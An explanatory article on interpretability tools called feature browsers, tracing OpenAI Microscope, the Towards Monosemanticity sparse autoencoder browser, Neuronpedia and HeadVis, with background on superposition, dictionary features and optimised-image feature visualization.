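# Feature browsers for neural networks, from OpenAI Microscope to sparse autoencoder interfaces

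## Network units, sparse autoencoders and the tools that display them

A feature browser is a website that gives each internal component of a neural network its own page, showing which inputs make the component respond and how it affects the network's output. Most of the people who build and use these sites work in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. They need the sites because engineers don't design a network's components individually. Training produces a very long list of components that have positions, such as number 447 in layer 4c, but no names.

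The length of the list depends on the network. An image classifier may have thousands or tens of thousands of components. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used one language model to describe every neuron in another, the older GPT-2, which has 307,200 neurons according to OpenAI's announcement of the work. By autumn 2026, users of the public platform Neuronpedia could search some 50 million components from dozens of models.

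OpenAI's *Microscope*, a browser for image networks, makes claims about specific neurons easier to check by giving each neuron its own page and link. Suppose a researcher claims that neuron 4c:447 in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. To check this without Microscope, a reader has to find the same version of InceptionV1, of which there were five, and produce pictures of what the three neurons respond to. OpenAI reported that Microscope cuts the wait per neuron from minutes to seconds.

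### Layers, neurons and tokens

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, with one neuron producing each number in the new list. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and, in the common design known as ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero. Its output for a given input is called its activation. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 activations, and it often helps to think of them as one point in a 512-dimensional space.

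In an image network, the same detector runs at every position in the picture. Researchers call the full set of copies a channel, and the channel is usually what they mean by a "neuron" in such a network.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model whose tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at each token, so it has a hundred activations for a passage of a hundred tokens. At the end of its calculation, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits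 affect them.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on one token at a time. Both kinds of layer read from and add to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A browser can give a page to any unit, meaning a neuron, a channel, an attention head or a learned combination of neurons.

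### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One page per neuron would be enough if each neuron stood for one thing, and some neurons come close to that. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first of the circuits articles in the online journal Distill, draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. It describes neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle, and a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing.

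The same network has a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues synthesised an image to excite the neuron and found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in it, which ruled out the explanation that the neuron responds to some property cats and cars share. They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The dog-head neuron is not polysemantic, because the varied pictures it responds to are all views of one thing.

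The standard example of a polysemantic neuron in a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The neuron, found in a very small model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send to ask for pages) and Korean text. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. Luger and colleagues describe one that links the two halves of a year, links the pieces of a long word and, separately, helps measure the width of a line of text.

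Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for a browser. The page for such a neuron shows dissimilar examples that no short label fits, and connections between these neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a combination of activations across the layer) and letting the directions overlap. In a layer with two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane. Only two directions on a plane can be perpendicular, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If each stands for a different property, the first neuron's value changes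 whenever any of the three is present, so the neuron looks polysemantic. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so larger layers can fit far more properties. Superposition works as long as the overlapping properties seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found what appears to be an example in the weights of InceptionV1, where layer 4c has a neuron for cars alone and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

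Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, including models in which only one neuron is active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They traced this to the training loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the correct next token. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text has four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training favours the polysemantic neuron, they left the network as it was and looked for the directions afterwards.

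### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that searches for those directions in activations recorded from the first. The aim is to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few ingredients:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the layer's activations at one token, and b is a constant offset. Each d_i is a direction, a list of numbers the same length as x, and f_i(x) is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. The set of directions is the dictionary, and one direction together with its activation f_i is a dictionary feature. Researchers usually just write "feature", but they also use that word for properties a network might represent, whether or not anyone has found them. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons, and nearly all the f_i should be zero at any one token.

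So many zeros are expected because most concepts are irrelevant most of the time. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which a model might use concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature, while unrelated concepts such as plumbing can stay at zero.

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the activations of the dictionary features:

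f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)_i

The encoder first subtracts b_d, the offset written as b in the sum above, from the activations. It then multiplies the result by W_e, a table of weights with one row per dictionary feature. This gives each feature a score for how well the activations match its row's pattern. Next, the encoder adds b_e, a constant for each feature that acts as a threshold when it is negative. Finally, ReLU sets every negative score to zero, which turns those features off.

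The two-neuron layer shows why this can work. Let the three rows of W_e be the three directions, and let all the constants be zero. If only the second property is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). The three scores are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0, so all three strengths are recovered correctly from two activations. If the first and second properties occur together at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the activations are (0, 0) and none of the properties can be recovered.

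The second half, the decoder, adds the directions back up according to the sum above and produces a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following as small as possible, averaged over a great many samples:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the total activation, so it favors explanations with a few strong features over those with hundreds of weak ones. Bricken and colleagues kept every d_i at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the f_i and lengthening the d_i to match. The formula doesn't include the network's predictions, so a dictionary feature's effect on the output is separate evidence about whether the feature is real, and Bricken and colleagues used it that way.

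Sparse autoencoders are an approximate form of dictionary learning, a much older technique. Bricken and colleagues chose them over stronger methods partly because they work on very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might find patterns that the network itself cannot read. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as capable as one.

*Towards Monosemanticity* studies a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. Its dictionaries, trained on MLP activations from 8 billion tokens, range from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the analysis concerns a run called A/1, which has 4,096 features. The letter identifies the transformer, and the digit identifies the dictionary training run. A second transformer, B, differed only in its random initialization. Feature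 3450 of run A/1, which responds to Arabic script, is therefore labeled A/1/3450.

Few of these directions correspond to a single neuron. When Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the work on a different one-layer model, 4% of the directions were well explained by one neuron and another 4% by two to ten. The remaining 92% were spread widely across the layer.

In 2023 it was unclear how well the method would work on large models, and results since then have been mixed. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports a dictionary of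 16 million features. When GPT-4's activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performs like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A browser of dictionary features therefore shows an approximation of the network. The builder also chooses the size of the dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of dictionary quality that they trusted.

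Later methods change what the autoencoder has to reproduce or the form of its intermediate representation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It builds attribution graphs from them, which are diagrams of which units influenced which on a single prompt. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) made the method available for open models. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a version that uses text as the intermediate representation. One copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Neuronpedia hosts a demo on two open models.

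### The tools by date

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of the smallest GPT-2 model. The table gives the date Neuronpedia started and the release dates of the other tools.

| Date | Tool | Introduced by | Units on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 March 2020 | Distill circuits articles | Olah and colleagues | Neurons, mostly of InceptionV1 |
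| 2020 | Microscope | OpenAI | Neurons of several image networks |
| 9 May 2023 | GPT-2 neuron viewer | Bills and colleagues | 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 |
| Summer 2023 | Neuronpedia | Lin | At first, neurons of GPT2-Small |
| 4 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* browser | Bricken and colleagues | Features from 90 dictionaries, one-layer transformers |
| 21 May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* feature pages | Templeton and colleagues | Dictionary features of Claude 3 Sonnet |
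| 6 June 2024 | GPT-4 feature visualizer | OpenAI | Dictionary features of GPT-4 and GPT-2 small |
| 27 March 2025 | Attribution graph interface | Ameisen and colleagues | Transcoder features active on one prompt |
| 29 May 2025 | Attribution graph explorer on Neuronpedia | Anthropic | The same, for open models |
| 4 May 2026 | HeadVis | Luger and colleagues | Attention heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemma 3 |
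| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoder demo | Anthropic, with Neuronpedia | Activations of Gemma 27B and Llama 70B, explained in text |

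## Deciding what gets a page and an address

Neurons are the easiest units to build a browser around because the network's design already fixes their number and order. Microscope, which OpenAI released in April 2020, used the existing neurons as its units. Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter were the main contributors, and Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah also worked on it.

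OpenAI described the networks on the site as "model organisms", the term biologists use for the few species, such as fruit flies, that they study repeatedly. Its announcement gave their number as eight in one place and nine in another. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine. They included ResNet v2 as well as AlexNet and InceptionV1, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and 2014. The list was short because every network has a great many neurons, and making pictures for all of them raises different difficulties in each network.

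### How Microscope worked

A Microscope user chose what OpenAI called a location and a technique. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's metaphor, in which the location is where the user points the microscope and the technique is the lens. The locations in a network form a graph whose nodes are layers, each with hundreds of units, and whose edges show which layer feeds which.

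Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) describes the lenses. Feature visualization produces an optimised image, a synthetic picture that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are the pieces of training images that excite it most. Synthetic tuning curves, an idea from neuroscience, plot the unit's response to a family of artificial test patterns. Microscope also showed images from DeepDream, a 2015 program that alters a picture to exaggerate the patterns a network detects in it. Most lenses worked at only one scale, so a user could get an optimised image for a unit but not for the whole node that contains it.

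OpenAI made the pictures in advance, millions of them according to VentureBeat, which made the site quick. Doing so also served one of OpenAI's three stated reasons for building the site, which was to spare other researchers the computation. Interpretability needs little computing power compared with most machine learning research, but systematically visualizing a whole network can still take hundreds of GPU hours. The drawback of computing everything beforehand is that readers can look only at the inputs the builders ran.

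Speed was another reason. OpenAI credited the shorter wait with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. Nobody had expected these neurons, so researchers could only find them by browsing.

The remaining reason was that every neuron had a link, so that readers could check claims such as the one about the car detector. Researchers outside OpenAI used the links this way. In the diagrams of *CLIP enrichment circuits*, for instance, clicking any unit opens its Microscope page.

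OpenAI planned to add more models and techniques "in the coming months". One recorded expansion came in March 2021, when OpenAI added every neuron of RN50x4, a version of its image-and-text model CLIP. Besides the usual pictures, each neuron got a text feature visualization, a text counterpart of the optimised image. The addition seems to have taken a lot of work. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Petrov with helping to move Microscope to a different backend and mentions the "difficult technical challenges" of doing so.

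OpenAI had expected most of Microscope's value to come from "persistent, shared artifacts" that researchers could use to compare models over many years. It is unclear whether the site is still online in late 2026. An undated third-party browser covers only InceptionV1 and opens on a page titled *conv2d0 · Channel 0*. It has places for an optimised image, the ten ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most, and a crop from each showing the part responsible.

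### What a page for every neuron leaves out

When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photos through CLIP, they noticed that it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. The concept didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city" either. They guessed that the network stored it as a direction in the activations or as some more complicated shape. If so, a browser with a page for every neuron in CLIP could still have no page for San Francisco.

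InceptionV1, the network that researchers had studied most closely on Microscope, has a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle, with gaps between some of the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers learned dictionary features that detect curves at angles in those gaps. A Microscope user could have looked at every curve neuron and concluded that the network had no detectors at those angles.

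### The 2023 browser

The question of what gets a page took a new form for Bricken and colleagues, because their units were directions that an autoencoder had learned. Brian Chen built their browser with support from Shan Carter, who had worked on Microscope three years earlier. The browser covers the features of all 90 dictionaries, and the table compares its pages' contents with Microscope's.

| | Microscope (2020) | *Towards Monosemanticity* browser (2023) |
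|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons of image networks | Dictionary features of one-layer language models, with neurons for comparison |
| Address | Network, layer and number, as in InceptionV1 4c:447 | Model, training run and number, as in A/1/2357 |
| Real inputs | Pieces of training images with the largest activations | Text passages from several activation intervals |
| Synthetic inputs | Optimised images, DeepDream images | None |
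| Response to controlled inputs | Synthetic tuning curves | None |
| Effect on the output | None | Logit weights |
| Effect of removing the unit | None | Ablation, with underlining on the tokens it affects |
| Views beyond one unit | Graph of the layers | All features active on each token of 25 texts; a map of features |

The panels on the unit's effects are the largest addition. They were easy to provide because in a one-layer transformer a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so a builder can calculate it from the weights. A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 affects the output only through several more layers. Bricken and colleagues also needed these panels more than the builders of Microscope did, because they relied on a feature's effects as evidence that the network really uses it.

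The view of whole texts makes up for a weakness of single-feature pages. The Arabic-script feature A/1/3450 is inactive on five examples of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", which looks like a failure on the feature's own page. Bricken and colleagues found that another Arabic-script feature, A/1/3134, is active in those same five places. A reader can only notice this by starting from a passage and looking at all the features active on it. The map serves a similar purpose for whole dictionaries. It lays out the 4,096 features of A/1 and the 512 of A/0 using UMAP, a method that flattens many-dimensional data onto a plane while trying to keep neighbors close.

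Bricken and colleagues treated the browser as part of their evidence. They wrote that no summary could cover the variety of the features, and they encouraged readers to sort the pages at random and judge an unbiased sample. They also published pages for a control, a dictionary trained on the activations of a transformer with shuffled weights. Many of the control's features respond to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", so their pages look tidy. A tidy page is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything. The control's other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them.

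Cunningham and colleagues worked on the same method in parallel. According to Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham applied it to a six-layer model and found the dictionary features substantially easier to interpret than the neurons. As more groups trained dictionaries, they needed pages for them, which they could generate with open-source tools such as sae_vis instead of writing an interface from scratch.

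### Addresses for learned units

A neuron's number comes with the network, so 4c:447 identifies the same neuron for anyone with the same copy of InceptionV1. A dictionary feature has no number until someone trains a dictionary, and a second training run on the same network produces different features in a different order. The address of a feature, such as A/1/2357, therefore has to include the run. Runs differ in dictionary size and in λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, though A/0 to A/5 differ only in size. Bricken and colleagues leave the run out of an ordinary neuron's address, as in A/neurons/32.

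Readers can't tell from the numbers that two features are alike. The researchers found the closest match to A/1/3450 in the second transformer, B/1/1334, by comparing activations over about 41 million tokens, where the two have a correlation of 0.91. When they repeated the search for every feature in A/1, the median correlation with the best match in B/1 was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two transformers' neurons. So what a reader learns from one page often applies to another model, more often than it would with neurons, but someone has to find the corresponding page first.

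Neuronpedia's addresses follow the same plan, with a model, a source and an index. The source identifies the dictionary, usually with a name that describes how it was made. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists a source for Gemma 4 31B called 30-res-matryoshka-131k. This dictionary covers the residual stream at layer 30, has about 131,000 features, and uses the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. A source for Qwen 3 8B ends in "l0-80", where L0 is the number of features active on a token. The parts don't always come in the same order (Gemma 4 E2B has 17-matryoshka-res-65k), so the names are easier for people to decode than for programs.

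*ConceptViz* (2025), a system for exploring concepts in language models, uses one dictionary for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 features, so this small model has 425,984 features to address, even with only one dictionary size and one place in each layer.

### Feature splitting and empty pages

The size of the dictionary also affects what each page is about. The smallest dictionary, A/0, has one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. That feature, A/0/45, seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. A/1 has three base64 features, and A/2, with 16,384 features in total, has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

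The three features in A/1 differ in a way the researchers didn't expect. A/1/2357 responds more to letters and A/1/2364 more to digits, apparently because of the tokenizer. It would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so the model can predict that the token after a lone digit won't begin with a digit. The third feature, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to respond more to strings that decode to ordinary text.

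Splitting also affects common words. Feature A/0/341 responds to the word "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of words like "denominator" and "theorem". In A/2, one of its more specialized versions responds to "the" in writing about machine learning and raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier". By A/4, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in its own contexts.

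To trace such relations, Bricken and colleagues compared features from different runs by their activations. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two features' activations on only the tokens where the first feature was active. This measure is 1 when the activations are proportional and 0 when they never overlap. They did the same for the tokens where the second feature was active, kept the higher figure, and drew a link if it was above roughly 0.4. In the resulting diagram, features split as the dictionary grew, but some also merged with parts of others, so a page in a small dictionary doesn't simply have a set of "child" pages in a larger one.

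Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover and a smaller one covers more coarsely. If so, the exact number of pages matters less than one might think, and a small dictionary is a useful summary to read before a larger one. But they also consider the possibility that some features are not single directions, in which case there may be no correct count. Either way, "the base64 feature" is ambiguous, and anyone making a claim about it needs to give the full address.

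More pages account for more of the network. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and comparing the damage to the transformer's predictions with the damage from removing the layer altogether. By this measure, the features of A/1 recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and the 131,072 features of A/5 recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise treating such figures very cautiously, because each further gain is likely to need more features than the last.

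Some of the pages have little or nothing on them, so a builder can't take the size of a dictionary as the number of useful pages. Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 were dead, meaning that the researchers never saw them active, and another 292 were of ultralow density, or active extremely rarely. Together these made up about one in nine features. They remained even though Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent dead features during training, by periodically finding features that had stopped responding and resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. The number of live features was one measure they used to judge a run.

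### Neuronpedia as software

Microscope and the 2023 browser each displayed one organization's work. Many groups now put their units on Neuronpedia, though Johnny Lin didn't start it for that purpose. Lin built it in the summer of 2023 from OpenAI's data and code for GPT-2, with informal advice from William Saunders, and added data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of neuron examples. The early site centered on a game in which visitors wrote explanations of neurons. In early 2024, Lin closed the game under Joseph Bloom's direction and turned to serving researchers. An interface that let other programs use the site followed in March.

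After the turn to research, each collaboration tended to need a new kind of display, which Neuronpedia's small team had to build. AxBench, for example, needed pages for "concepts", an alternative to dictionary features. Lin published the code in March 2025 partly so that researchers could write such displays themselves. The software consists of separate services, so a group can keep Neuronpedia's pages and replace, say, the server that runs the models. A group can also run a private copy for its own dictionaries.

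Neuronpedia's data became public along with its code. The initial release was more than four terabytes and covered 11 models, over 60 million units, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than five terabytes. Anyone can download the data and load it into another copy of the site, so the pages could stay available if the original site shut down, though links to neuronpedia.org in published papers would break. For Microscope, OpenAI shared the code that made the pictures and allowed others to reuse the pictures, but the browser was a site that OpenAI ran.

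A feature page on Neuronpedia resembles the 2023 version, with the feature's top activations, top logits and density. Unlike Microscope, it also lets readers enter their own text and see how the feature responds. This requires the site to keep models running, more than 20 as of June 2026. Readers can collect pages into lists or embed them in other websites.

Neuronpedia now also has pages for probes (simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations) and for directions that users supply, as well as for dictionary features. It has brought back neuron pages too, in a collaboration with OpenAI on a model of Python code that OpenAI trained to have mostly zero weights. A neuron's page shows the residual stream's channels as vertical lines running into the neuron, with other neurons that write to or read from those channels at the sides. Neuronpedia warned users that nobody had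 fully validated the work. The approach resembles Bricken and colleagues' attempts to train a network whose neurons make sense individually, though they made the activations sparse rather than the weights.

### Pages for attention heads

Attention heads, like neurons, are easy to list because the network's designers fix their number. The hard part is deciding what to put on each head's page. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is the counterpart for heads of the feature pages used for neurons and dictionary features. Luger and colleagues explain why they couldn't simply reuse the panels from those pages.

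Attention heads are harder to display than neurons, partly because they produce more data. A page can show a neuron's 100 activations on a 100-token passage by coloring the text. At each token (the query), a head divides its attention among that token and all earlier ones (the keys), which gives 5,050 pairs for the same passage. A head also does two jobs. Its QK circuit determines which tokens it attends to, and its OV circuit determines what information it carries over from them. A neuron adds a single direction to the residual stream, with varying strength, while a head can write many different directions.

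HeadVis keeps the colored text, but a token's color shows the largest share of attention it gives to any one key. Hovering over the token shows where its attention goes, and a keyboard shortcut switches to the attention each token receives. HeadVis has two lists of top tokens, one for queries and one for keys, instead of a single list.

Logit weights wouldn't describe an attention head well, because the head's output depends on the information at the token it attends to. HeadVis instead shows attributions for a chosen pair of tokens. Using a dictionary of 10 million features, it breaks the attention score down into pairs of query and key features, and the output into pairs that each link a feature at the attended token to a feature the head writes.

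Luger and colleagues illustrate this with a head that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, but there is no earlier "gleam" here. The attributions show that the query feature is for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature is for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then carries over the line break. It works like any other induction head, except that it matches sounds.

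Another new panel helps readers check whether a head does several unrelated things. It plots the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For the head that handles years, split words and line widths, the three behaviors form separate clusters. For a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions, the points form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head does one general thing, which is to pick out content that the model has marked as relevant. They use the plots as a source of hypotheses, because behaviors could look separate in them without differing in any way that affects the attention score.

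The panel makes sense for heads because a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes to one direction, so later layers can only tell its meanings apart by using the outputs of other neurons. A head can write each of its behaviors to a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them using that head's output alone.

Examples from data are also limited for heads because the visible token may not be what matters. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attends strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". Attributions showed that a feature for Zambia was active at "a", and Luger and colleagues traced it to an earlier head that had copied it there from the name of a Zambian charity. They already suspected that the later head links places that don't belong together. They had tested it on 185 sentences that wrongly include one foreign city in a list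 of a country's cities, and in 98% of them the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Some of these tools are not available outside Anthropic. The open-source release leaves out the box for entering sentences like those 185 and the function that ranks heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which led to the earlier head. Anthropic published the interface and a specification for the servers behind it, but users have to supply their own servers. The hosted demo has stored attributions for a few examples.

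In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced that Neuronpedia had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Each address contains the model, the word "head", the layer and the head number, as in qwen3.5-0.8b/head/4/5. Like the addresses of neurons on Microscope, these don't need to name a training run. There are also far fewer heads than features. That Qwen model has 24 layers with 8 heads each, so it has 192 pages.

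The drawback, as with neuron pages, is that one page may have to cover several unrelated behaviors. Luger and colleagues want to break attention layers into units with one behavior each, as transcoders do fairly well for MLP layers, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. Several methods exist, including Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), and Neuronpedia already has pages for Lorsa units. In all the methods Luger and colleagues discuss, each learned unit writes to only one direction, so a behavior that needs many directions, such as copying whichever token followed the current one the last time it appeared, is spread over many pages.

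## Showing what a unit responds to with a synthesised image

The 2023 browser for language models had no equivalent of Microscope's optimised images, mainly because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. By then, a group of researchers centered on Tübingen had also tested how much people learn from such images, and the results gave reason to doubt their usefulness.

In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea of synthesising an image to show what a unit responds to. The later tests examined the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published in *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Distill article with pictures of every channel in InceptionV1.

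### From noise to picture

To make an optimised image, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of what happens in training. It starts from random noise and calculates the gradient, which is how fast the unit's activation would change as each pixel value increased. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, but one calculation gives the gradient for all of them.

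For a channel z, the quantity to maximize is its total activation over all positions i, j in the picture:

A(x) = Σ_ij layer[i, j, z]

A can also be the activation at a single position, which gives an image for one copy of the detector, or the score for a class such as "dog", which gives an image for that class. In DeepDream, which Microscope also used, A is the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. Squaring gives extra weight to activations that are already large, so DeepDream exaggerates whichever patterns are strongest.

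Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless strongly activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't fully understand why, but they suspected layers that skip positions or pool neighboring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network produce wrong outputs.

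Most research on the method has therefore been about constraints. One is a frequency penalty, which lowers the score of images whose neighboring pixels differ a lot. It removes noise, but it also discourages real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before every step, so that a pattern that only works at one exact alignment brings no lasting gain. With both, the program looks for

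x* = argmax_x { E_τ[A(τ(x))] − λR(x) }

Here τ is a random transformation, E_τ is the average over such transformations, R(x) measures how much neighboring pixels differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A decorrelated image space changes how the program moves through the possible images. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, and so do the three color channels. The program therefore adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of individual pixels. It rescales the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and it uses colors that don't vary together. This doesn't change which image is best, but it changes the direction of steepest improvement, and in practice it produces better pictures sooner. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

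"Feature Visualization" (2017) optimised each image over 2,560 steps in a colour-decorrelated Fourier space. Each step padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A stronger constraint than these random changes is to train a second model on real photographs and search only among images that this model considers likely. This gives the most realistic images, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

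### Several pictures of one unit

A single optimised image can mislead even when it is accurate. One image for neuron 4a:143 of InceptionV1 shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

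To get different images, they optimised several at once and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image, the program computes a table G, known as a Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of channels j and k in a layer:

G_jk = Σ_xy layer[x, y, j] · layer[x, y, k]

An entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The table thus summarizes the textures in an image without recording where they are. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images p and q:

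C = −Σ_p Σ_q≠p cos(G_p, G_q)

The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional, so images with the same textures lower the total, and the program has to find other ways to excite the unit. This produced several kinds of balls for neuron 5a:9, and cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55, the polysemantic neuron described earlier. However, the term can add unrelated details such as stray eyes, and it doesn't separate natural categories into different images, such as soccer balls in one and golf balls in another.

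CLIP's neurons made the problem worse, because one neuron may respond to photographs of a person, drawings of the person and the person's written name. Goh and colleagues developed *faceted* feature visualization, which lets a researcher choose the theme. They first train a simple classifier to distinguish images on a theme, such as faces or logos, from ordinary photographs, using the activations in an early layer. The program then maximizes

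f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where g(x) is the early layer's activations, f is the rest of the calculation up to the neuron, w is the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient ∇f filters out early activations that don't contribute to the neuron. Without this filter, the images were much worse. Goh and colleagues still had trouble getting optimised images from the largest CLIP models, for reasons they couldn't identify.

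### The case for the pictures, and two tests with people

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what causes a response from what accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs together with dogs' faces, so the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal which of the two it detects. An optimised image should contain only the part that causes the response. The method is also flexible enough to optimise for two neurons together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got a black-and-white mosaic by combining a "black and white" neuron with a "mosaic" neuron.

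An optimised image shows only what activates a unit most strongly. It may leave out inputs that bring the unit to 70% of its maximum, and its appearance depends on constraints that people chose partly because the results looked good. Critics also suspected that researchers published only their clearest pictures.

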